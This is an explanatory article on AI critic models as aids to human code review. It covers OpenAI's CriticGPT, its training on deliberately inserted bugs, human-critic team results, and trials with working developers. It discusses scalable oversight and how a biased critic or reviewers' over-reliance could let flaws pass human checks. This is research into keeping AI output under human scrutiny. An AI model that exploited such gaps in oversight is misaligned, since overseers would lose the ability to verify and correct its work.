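# AI critics and code-review tools as multipliers of human code review

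## Code review and the idea of multiplying a reviewer

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change enters the shared code. Many software companies, perhaps most, do this in some form. Language models now write a large part of the code that reviewers read, and companies have begun to give reviewers models that read the code first and point out bugs. Experiments and company records can partly show how much more a human reviewer can do with that help, and whether the gain keeps up with the extra code that models write.

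The unit of review is the pull request (Meta calls it a diff), a set of code changes that an author submits for review before merging them into the main version. On GitHub, a site where programmers host and share code, a pull request includes a description of the change, the discussion about it, the results of automated tests and the changed lines, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. Reviewers attach their comments to particular lines. At Google, the author sends the change to one or more reviewers and revises it in response to their comments until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". Someone who owns that part of the code must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone with training in the programming language must approve the style. One person often gives all three approvals.

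### What review is for

Code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the code inspection, a formal procedure in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Modern review is less formal, and programmers do it at their own desks when it suits them, but finding defects is still the reason they give most often. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first motive. Another 39% ranked improving the code first, for example by making it more readable or removing dead code.

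Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 real review comments by subject. Only 14% were about defects, and most of those concerned simple logical slips, such as a corner case the author had overlooked. Comments about improving the code were twice as common as those about defects. They suggest this is because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough to find deeper problems. Programmers told them that finding defects takes more understanding than any other goal of review, and one tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time".

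*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, citing these results and a later Microsoft study that found reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic. But the same studies also found other benefits of review, so they support removing the human only if those benefits don't matter or can come from somewhere else. Review helps keep a design coherent, because the owner of a piece of code asks whether a change that works also fits. It also spreads knowledge, since the reviewer learns what a colleague has built and the author learns how the rest of the system behaves. Google says it values review less for checking correctness than for ensuring that other engineers can understand the code years later.

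Review also makes someone answerable for the change. The engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability among colleagues as shared, something like a social contract. When a language model was the reviewer, they felt accountable only to their own standards. A developer quoted in *What are code reviews even for?* said the final review could not go to an AI because "my approval puts my name on it." That article appeared in Engineering Enablement, a newsletter from a company that sells analytics on developers' work. A tool that finds bugs helps with one purpose of review but may not help with the others.

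### Why reading became the constraint

People find fewer errors in code when they read it faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects measurements from older studies of code inspection, including a 1991 study by Russell. The last column of the table below is the product of the other two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
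| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors who went five times as fast found about the same number of errors per hour. If the code was equally buggy at each speed, they missed most of the errors in the extra lines. In another study in the same collection, the number of errors found per hour varied more, but the share of lines in which inspectors found errors also fell as they sped up. The size of the change matters too. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an AgileConnection account of an old study by a vendor of review software, reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than about 200 lines to review.

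None of this was a crisis when writing code was slow. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that engineering time used to be expensive enough for managers to filter ideas before anyone wrote the code. With that filter gone, he says, "review is the only gate left". Gill has a product to sell, and CodeRabbit sponsored the survey Kerner reports, in which 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review capacity is the number of changes a group of reviewers can examine properly in a given time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence, finding a review bottleneck downstream of coding agents in data from 718 firms.

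People probably can't review much more than they already do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who had recently commented on pull requests at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. According to Engineering Enablement, developers would like to spend about 7% of their time on review, or under three hours of a 40-hour week.

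AI-written code can also need more careful review per line. Over the years, a reviewer learns colleagues' habits, such as being careless with dates or always writing tests, and reads their code accordingly. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that this doesn't work with a language model, because its competence is uneven and partly random. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

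### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers had been working on a more general form of this problem for years. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their output, and those judgments are useful only where people can tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge well alone. Many of the proposed methods use AI to provide that help.

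Maja Trębacz, who works on code review at OpenAI, writes in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that the aim is for the human ability to verify code to grow "as quickly as AI's capability to produce code". The amount of code is as much of a problem as its difficulty. A competent engineer could judge most pull requests quite well given an afternoon for each, but there are too many to spend that long on each one. Trębacz worries about bugs that cause severe incidents, and also that a company could produce so much code that its people stop understanding what the code does.

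The plan assumes that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs," as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A reviewer looking for a loop that runs one time too many has to suspect every loop in the program, but one who is told which loop it is can check by working through a single input. A critic model (a language model trained or prompted to point out errors in a given piece of work) can therefore search for bugs and leave the person to check what it finds.

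That seems right for most bugs, but not all. Trębacz recalls several times dismissing an AI comment on their own code, then discovering after an hour of investigation that the comment was correct. A hurried reviewer would have stopped at the dismissal, and bugs that take an hour to confirm are probably not trivial.

Later work on code builds on an experiment that Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran on summaries of short texts. They asked paid labelers to list everything wrong with a summary, and showed some of them eight critiques written by a model. Labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. Because they might have been accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had writers hide a deliberate flaw in some summaries. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, and the writers judged nearly the same share of their criticisms valid in both cases.

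Two other findings also apply to code. The help saved no time. The models could also often tell that a summary was flawed but not identify the flaw, so a critic's failure to report one is weak evidence that the work is sound. The experiment's main limitation is its simple task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary and finds it fairly easy. Code is a harder test, and two years later OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in it.

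### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a critic is. Suppose a piece of code contains 20 bugs, and a critic reports 30 problems, 12 of which are real bugs. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real bugs, is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Its recall, the share of the bugs that it reports, is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and it misses the other eight. The remaining 18 reports are spurious findings, which are not worth acting on because the bug does not exist (a hallucinated bug) or the complaint is trivial (a nitpick).

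Developers can trade one number for the other. Trębacz describes telling GPT-5 to list every possible issue in a change, which gives high recall and poor precision, or to report only serious bugs it is sure of, which does the reverse. Where to stop depends on what a false alarm costs. In a blog post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write the value of showing a finding to a developer as, in slightly simplified notation,

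$$p \times S - V - (1 - p) \times F$$

where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage a false alarm does, for instance by sending someone off to fix code that worked.

In an invented example, checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would take an hour to deal with later is then worth reporting if the chance that it is real is above about 21%, so even the critic with 40% precision is useful if its findings are bugs like this. Reporting a minor flaw that would take 5 minutes to deal with later only breaks even if the flaw is certain to be real. A precision figure therefore means little unless we also know how serious the findings are.

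Both numbers are also harder to measure than the example suggests. Nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains, so researchers estimate recall on bugs they have planted or that someone has already found. A critic gets no credit on such a test for finding a new bug. Measured precision depends on who judges the comments. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade its reviewer's comments, but according to Trębacz they struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs.

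### Three meanings of "multiplier"

People who call an AI critic a multiplier for human review can mean that reviewers catch more bugs in each change, spend less time on each change, or have fewer changes to read. A critic can do one of these without the others. A reviewer who has eight hours a week and needs half an hour for each pull request can get through 16. If a critic helps the reviewer catch more bugs in the same half hour, the code gets safer but the number stays at 16. If the critic cuts the half hour to 20 minutes, the number rises to 24. It also rises to 24 if a machine approves a third of the pull requests by itself and the reviewer reads the other 16 as before. Only the savings in time and in reading raise review capacity, which is what is needed as the volume of code grows.

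The gain in bugs caught depends on how much the reviewer's findings overlap with the critic's. In the earlier example of code with 20 bugs, say the reviewer alone would find 10 and the critic finds 12. If the two miss bugs independently of each other, a reviewer who keeps reading carefully and accepts every correct finding catches about 16, while one who only checks the critic's list catches 12. The second reviewer misses about four more bugs because of over-reliance, which means checking less carefully because an AI has already checked. Researchers can test this kind of gain fairly cleanly by planting bugs and comparing people who have a critic with people who don't, as Saunders and colleagues did with flawed summaries.

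Time savings are harder to establish. If understanding a change takes, say, 60% of a review, a critic that doesn't speed up understanding can raise a reviewer's output by two thirds at most, even if it removes all the other work. Reviewers' own impressions are uncertain evidence. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, yet those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the tools save no time, because people with heavier workloads may have been more likely to start using them.

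The evidence on changes that no human reads comes mainly from companies' records of their own systems, such as the one Meta uses to approve low-risk diffs. Because Meta selects these diffs for their low risk, a good record on them is weak evidence about other changes. According to Engineering Enablement, Meta's own team warns that less knowledge may pass between engineers as automated approval spreads, an effect that would not show up in a count of failures.

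## CriticGPT: a model trained to find bugs, and the people who used it

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers. The company uses their grades in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people rate highly. If a grader overlooks a bug and rates the code highly, training pushes the model towards writing similar code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model to point out such bugs, and how people performed with its help.

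The graders were paid contractors who checked ChatGPT's replies to single questions. The researchers took the replies from OpenAI's own training data and kept those in which at least half the lines were Python. The replies averaged 300 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), probably a few dozen lines of code. The researchers chose code partly because OpenAI hoped to have AI do much of its research on AI alignment, which would involve a lot of programming. Complaints about code are also easier to check than complaints about a conversation.

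CriticGPT takes a question and an answer as input and writes a critique that quotes passages of the code and comments on each one. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that someone could get round the check by giving another directory a similar name; for example, /safedir-private/passwords.txt would pass. CriticGPT also criticised the function for only reading files and for error messages that might reveal sensitive details, but McAleese and colleagues say it overstated these problems. A person reading this critique would have one serious bug to fix and a couple of complaints to consider and probably dismiss.

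### Bugs made to order

To train the critic, the researchers needed plenty of code with known bugs. Contractors supplied it in a step the researchers called tampering. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to introduce subtle bugs, then described each one in writing as if they had just caught it in code review. The contractor also ran a critic model on the edited code three times to verify that it missed the bug at least once.

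That last rule was fairly lenient, and the researchers didn't strictly enforce it. A critic that catches a bug 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three independent attempts. Even so, the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The researchers also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others an early version of CriticGPT.

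Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a problem that didn't exist. The contractor also assessed how concise each critique was and how good it was overall compared with the others. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they occasionally rated a model's critique higher.

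### Why a known bug helps the rater

The researchers could have skipped the tampering and asked contractors to compare critiques of ordinary answers, but style could easily have decided the rankings. Suppose one critique claims that a library function misbehaves when its input is empty, and another is nicely written and criticizes the variable names. To rank them properly, the contractor has to check the claim about the library, which could take as long as reviewing the code from scratch. If both critiques miss a serious bug, the contractor may well miss it too and not mark them down. If the answer has no serious bug, a critic learns very little from the comparison.

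With tampered code, contractors knew at least one thing that a good critique had to contain, which made their ratings more consistent. Contractors who rated the same critique agreed far more often on whether it mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or covered everything important. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary, low-rated answer was better, but they agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it.

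The researchers also trained some critics only on comparisons of unmodified code. These did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because the inconsistent rankings gave a poor training signal. GPT-4, rather than people, graded that test, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers thought it large enough to skip a human evaluation.

Knowing about the bug in tampered code doesn't help the rater disprove a false claim about, say, an obscure library, though. This experiment's measurements of spurious findings are therefore less reliable than its measurements of bugs caught, and they may undercount false claims that sound plausible.

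### From rankings to a critic

The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads a critique and predicts how highly contractors would rank it. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic to write critiques that score higher. No person has to read the critiques at this stage, so the critic can get feedback on many more than contractors could rank.

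CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same base model, and the researchers used less computing power to fine-tune CriticGPT. On inserted bugs, contractors still preferred its critiques to those ChatGPT wrote when prompted to criticise, and it missed fewer bugs. After comparing models of several sizes, the researchers estimated that to do as well, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT, unlike ChatGPT, had been trained on.

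Results on natural bugs were mixed. After reinforcement learning, more of the bugs the critic reported were real, but it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the critic because ChatGPT had had much more training. The critic had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

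The researchers also trained classifiers that only predicted whether code had been tampered with. The critics often caught bugs that these classifiers missed, although Saunders and colleagues' findings on summaries might suggest that classifiers would detect more than critics could explain. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to look for particular problems evidently brought out knowledge that a yes-or-no question did not.

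### Force Sampling Beam Search

To get more findings from the cautious critic, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which Maja Trębacz proposed and built. A language model normally stops writing when it predicts that the text should end. In this procedure, a program adds the marker that opens a quotation from the code, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it.

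In the first round, the program forces one quotation and samples four versions of what follows. The reward model scores them and the program keeps the best two. In the second round, it forces another quotation at the end of each of these and samples four continuations of each, making eight new critiques. It repeats this for two more rounds. The total is 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques for each piece of code. From all 28, the program picks the one with the highest value of

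$$\text{reward-model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

The reward model tends to give lower scores to critiques with nitpicks and invented bugs, because contractors did. The second term adds a bonus for each passage the critique highlights. Suppose a short critique highlights two passages and has a reward-model score of 3.0, while a longer one highlights five and scores 2.1 (these numbers are made up). With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 3.2 to 2.6, but with a modifier of 0.5, the long one does, 4.6 to 4.0. The long critique is more likely to include the bug that matters, but also more likely to include something spurious.

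Developers can therefore choose how many bugs to risk missing without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four settings, whose critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlighted passages. They used the setting that averaged four for most of the results reported for CriticGPT. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting gave them high precision, so the critic's training seems to have mattered as well as the search.

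Nobody knew which setting was best for the graders. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect separate human grades at each setting, train a model on each set of grades, and compare the results. McAleese and colleagues say this would have cost too much.

### The critic against unaided people

The researchers tested critics and people on two kinds of buggy code. In one set, contractors had inserted the bugs. The other set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a contractor had noticed during ordinary grading. These natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find, which isn't surprising since a person had already found each one.

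The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

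Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The result is more impressive because the contractors who collected the bugs had tried to find ones that a critic would miss, but had made no similar effort to fool people.

McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques and concluded that people did worse than the critic mainly because they made fewer comments. The second reason was a lack of specialist knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of some bugs. So part of the critic's advantage may be that it doesn't tire. The researchers also say that some people could surely beat these models, and that their contractors represent the people OpenAI paid to do this work. The gap would probably have been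 smaller for engineers reviewing a program they maintain, because they know its libraries and what it is supposed to do.

Fifty minutes is also a long time to spend on a few dozen lines. At that pace, a developer who spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review could finish only 7 to 12 such snippets. The human results therefore come from fairly slow, careful reading, and reviewers in a hurry would presumably have missed more.

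### People with a critic

In the human–critic teams, contractors started with a critique that CriticGPT had already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but edited or added comments less often.

The researchers compared these teams with unaided people, CriticGPT and ChatGPT on natural bugs. Raters judged whether each critique was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs.

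| Comparison | More comprehensive | Fewer spurious findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team and unaided person | Team | Unaided person |
| Team and CriticGPT | About equal | Team |
| CriticGPT and unaided person | CriticGPT | Unaided person |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | CriticGPT | CriticGPT |

CriticGPT helped contractors write substantially more comprehensive reviews, but it also led them to report more false or trivial problems than they would have alone. The contractors removed some of CriticGPT's spurious findings but didn't make its critiques more comprehensive. Someone who cared only about catching bugs could have used CriticGPT by itself and saved the contractors' time. The contractors were useful for filtering out false findings, which were common enough to make this necessary. The researchers say that even after training, the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was "still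 quite high".

The teams look better if we take both measures together. The search procedure can make CriticGPT's critiques shorter, which lowers the rate of spurious findings but makes the critic miss more. When the researchers plotted this trade-off, the teams had a better balance of the two than CriticGPT alone at any setting. To match the teams' rate of spurious findings, CriticGPT alone would have had to give up some comprehensiveness.

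The teams probably didn't catch more because the contractors rarely added comments of their own. In the earlier example of code with 20 bugs, a reviewer who kept reading carefully caught about 16 with the critic's help, and one who only checked the critic's list caught 12. The contractors who used CriticGPT got a result closer to the second reviewer's. They may have stopped looking once they had a list to work from, or the critic may already have reported most of what they would have found. It's impossible to tell from the experiment which is true. The difference would matter a great deal to a company, because training and encouragement might fix the first problem, while the second would mean that the person had little to add.

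*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) cites CriticGPT as a case where the AI outperformed individual people but the human-AI team did not outperform the AI. That is right about comprehensiveness, but it leaves out the reduction in spurious findings. The researchers studied the same problem in fact-checking, where they could compare judgments against answers from high-quality raters. Their AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. When people rated every sentence, AI help made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI.

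Dividing the work between people and the AI did beat the AI alone. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the 280 it was least sure of. People were right on 71.3% of those 280, compared with 60.5% for the AI. When people also had some help from the AI, this split raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The kind of help also mattered. On the difficult sentences, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, which is how an experimenter would measure over-reliance. People who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had gathered did not have this problem and were more accurate overall. In a later round, after the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

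A pre-filled critique resembles the riskier kind of help because it gives reviewers a conclusion before they have read the code. The comparison holds only partly, since a comment on a particular line is often easier to check than a verdict on a whole factual statement. But OpenAI's 2024 announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug.

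### Where the 63% figure comes from

The figure people quote most often from this work, 63%, refers to two different comparisons. McAleese and colleagues say in their abstract that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI says in its announcement that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Both are correct, as the researchers measured the two rates separately, on natural bugs, and they happened to be almost the same.

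| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT and unaided person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Team and unaided person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

Conventional 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these. All three rates would still be clearly above the 50% we'd expect if raters had no preference, but the gap between 62.8% and 60.4% would no longer be meaningful. Raters preferred the critic's own critiques to an unaided person's about as often as they preferred the ones a contractor had cleaned up.

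The announcement opens by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that when another trainer compared an assisted critique with an unassisted one, they preferred the assisted one about 60% of the time. That preference rate does not directly measure how many bugs anyone caught, though the wording could easily suggest that it does. The researchers warn that style affects preferences and can make a model look better than it is, which is a reason to put more weight on the results for known bugs, where critics also beat people.

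The figure of more than 80% is for inserted bugs, and it drops sharply, to 63%, for natural ones. Inserted bugs were harder for people and closer to what CriticGPT had trained on. Natural bugs are a better guide to ordinary use, although this sample slightly overstates how well human reviewers do, because someone had already found every bug in it.

### Answers that a person had called flawless

Neither set of test code contained the bugs a company should worry about most, the natural ones that people overlook. In an experiment that came closer to testing for these, the researchers had the critic critique many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", this time without the search procedure. Most of these answers weren't code, so the critic was mostly working outside the subject it had trained on.

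When the critique described a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The two percentages cover different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding mistakes. The 24% is a share of only the answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of all the answers, people with critiques found serious problems in 12% of the total, twice as many as the second contractor did. If it reported problems in a quarter of them, the two methods found the same number. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because a false critique persuaded them.

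The comparison does suggest that the critic was good at choosing which answers to check again. A person who reread only the answers it flagged would find a serious problem in about one in four, compared with one in 17 for a person who reread everything. Starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest further raised the chance of finding a real problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations. For a company with more code than its reviewers can read, this might be more useful than a longer list of comments on each change, if the company can accept missing problems in answers the critic doesn't flag.

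### Competition problems, where the critic didn't help

In most of these experiments, people judged whether other people's critiques were good. The researchers also ran an experiment with a definite right answer. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which solution was correct, and they couldn't run the code.

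The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the way they found the solutions put the bugs in the failing ones beyond what the critic could spot. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve one, while the critic got a single attempt at each critique.

This result qualifies the idea that checking code is easier than writing it. That may well be true for equal effort, but here the model that wrote the code got far more attempts than the model that checked it. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, and the researchers didn't try giving it much more computing power. The test is therefore weak evidence about what critics can do in general, and no evidence about models from 2026. But it shows that a critic that is good at finding ordinary bugs can be useless to a person facing a harder problem.

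### What the experiment left open

OpenAI wanted better critiques so that it could train better models, but the researchers never tested whether better critiques had that effect. A test would have required training one model on grades from people with a critic and another on grades from people without one, then comparing the code each model wrote. Because of the cost, the researchers assumed that people who catch more bugs give grades that produce a better model. They note that this could be wrong if the critic is biased. Different graders' mistakes partly cancel out, but a critic's bias may push all of the grades in the same direction, and the model will learn that bias.

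Later researchers have shown that critiques can improve code without human graders. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic when another model used its critique to write a revision that passed tests. On hard competition problems, the other model's success rate was 7.9% without critiques, 11.8% after one round of critique and 15.2% after three. When the model criticised its own work without this training, it reached 8.4%.

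*Critique-Coder* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's question because it concerns how critique affects the training of the model that writes the code. A small model trained both to solve problems and to judge solutions scored 59.0 on a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than one trained only to solve problems. Training on critique alone worked less well than training on problem-solving alone.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) tests critics on coding agents that fix reported bugs in real software projects, rather than on short problems. Small critic models raised the success rates of six larger agents by 5.6% to 16.0%. All three results are encouraging about the value of critiques, but they don't show whether critics help people give better grades, because their benchmarks check code with automated tests. OpenAI wanted human judgment for tasks without such tests.

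The experiment also doesn't show whether CriticGPT saves time. McAleese and colleagues report the median of 50 minutes but don't compare how long people took with and without the critic. Saunders and colleagues had found that critiques of summaries saved no time. With CriticGPT, a reviewer might have saved time on writing but lost it checking hallucinated bugs. The team results are evidence for a multiplier only in the sense that people report more of the serious problems in each piece of code. They don't show that a reviewer could handle more pieces of code in a day. The controlled trials that researchers have since run with working developers are better suited to that question.

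Every answer was also a single short piece of code, with no other files for the critic to consult. In a company's code base, a change can be harmless on its own but break something in a file that the critic never sees. The contractors described each inserted bug as a problem at a particular place. Real bugs can be spread over many lines, and the researchers didn't test whether a critic could find or explain those. OpenAI warned that if an answer is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to judge it.

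In June 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its grading work. Trębacz and colleagues later built a different reviewer for the company's engineers' code, which can search the whole code base and run the code. They wrote in December 2025 that CriticGPT had been built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

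## Controlled trials with working developers

The contractors who used CriticGPT critiqued a few dozen lines of code at a time for an AI company. Working developers read longer programs and look for more than bugs. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI-written review affects such developers. The 29 participants had programmed for an average of 11 years, and all but one were working as developers.

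The participants reviewed small Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had inserted 48 issues across 12 programs. Most of these issues made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and about a quarter to a third made it do the wrong thing. The researchers chose this mix because it is similar to what reviewers find in practice.

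Developers started 24 reviews from scratch, 24 from a review by GPT-4, and 24 from a complete list of the inserted issues. GPT-4's review appeared in the editor as comments the developer could keep, change or delete. The researchers had written the list of issues and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers that an AI had produced it. This let them test a critic better than any that existed, one that caught every inserted issue and raised no false alarms.

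| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Kept from the review provided (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Inserted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Total time, mean (median) | 42 (37) min | 56 (42) min | 57 (50) min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review led developers to report more issues but not to catch more of the inserted ones. Two other developers rated how serious the issues were, from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (must be fixed before the code is accepted). The average was 2.2 for the inserted issues, 1.8 for other issues that people found unaided, and 1.6 for other issues that GPT-4 reported. One of GPT-4's minor comments suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed a number converter that used base 8 instead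 of base 16 for hexadecimal.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their finding of no improvement is imprecise. By their regression, a developer who would find half the inserted issues alone might find anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with GPT-4's review, so the experiment rules out a huge benefit but could have missed a useful one.

### Where reviewers looked

A list of AI findings draws a reviewer's attention to particular places in the code. This helps if the bugs are there, because the reviewer will read those lines more carefully than usual. But a bug elsewhere could get less scrutiny than it would have without AI, because a function with no comments starts to look safe, and a reviewer who has just dealt with nine findings may feel that the job is done.

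Tufano and colleagues concluded that starting from GPT-4's comments narrowed where developers commented. Developers who started from nothing commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's comments reported more issues but covered only 371 lines. In one program, three unaided developers raised eight issues at places neither of the others had commented on, compared with three such issues among three developers who had GPT-4's review.

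Some of that overlap is automatic, because developers who keep the same comments will have commented on the same lines. The number of issues developers added themselves is a better guide. They added about 4.7 to GPT-4's list, compared with 7.7 they reported when working alone. But as with CriticGPT's contractors, GPT-4's list may already have covered much of what they would have added.

GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the inserted issues on average. If GPT-4 and an unaided developer missed issues independently, together they should have caught about 71%, well above the actual 50%. Narrowed attention probably explains part of the shortfall, but the experiment can't show how much, because GPT-4 may have caught mostly the easy issues.

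An older experiment with human comments points the other way. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them a comment about one bug, supposedly from another reviewer. The researchers expected those developers to find more bugs of the same type and fewer of other types. The comment didn't make them measurably worse at finding other types. It did help with one type that reviewers don't normally think about, a missing check for an empty ("null") value. Developers who had seen a comment about one were much more likely to find another.

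The two results may be compatible. Spadini and colleagues showed each developer a single comment, and the developer still had to write the whole review. In the later experiment, developers opened a file that already contained a review, typically with nine comments. A reminder about one kind of bug is probably less distracting than a review that looks finished.

If lists do narrow attention, the effect is worse for teams. Two colleagues who review the same change separately usually notice different things, which is much of the reason for having two reviewers. If both start from the same AI comments, the second reviewer adds less. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. That should protect their attention, but then the AI can't save them time.

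### What it costs to check a finding

The AI reviews didn't save time in this experiment. Average times were higher with them, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as faulty.

This makes sense if reviewers continue to read the code. An AI review saves them from writing up the problems it lists, but they have to read each finding, locate the code and work out whether the claim is true. Developers given the complete review, which contained nothing false, still spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for developers who wrote their own from scratch.

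*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing ChatGPT's reviews of 240 pull requests with the human ones. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. To find the other 90%, reviewers would still have had to do their usual inspection, as well as check ChatGPT's suggestions.

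*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial that Meta ran with its own engineers in late 2024. The trial tested a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch to fix the problem. Reviewers who saw these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each diff. They felt responsible for checking the patch as well as the original code. Without changing the model, Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, and kept showing them to the code's authors. The slowdown disappeared.

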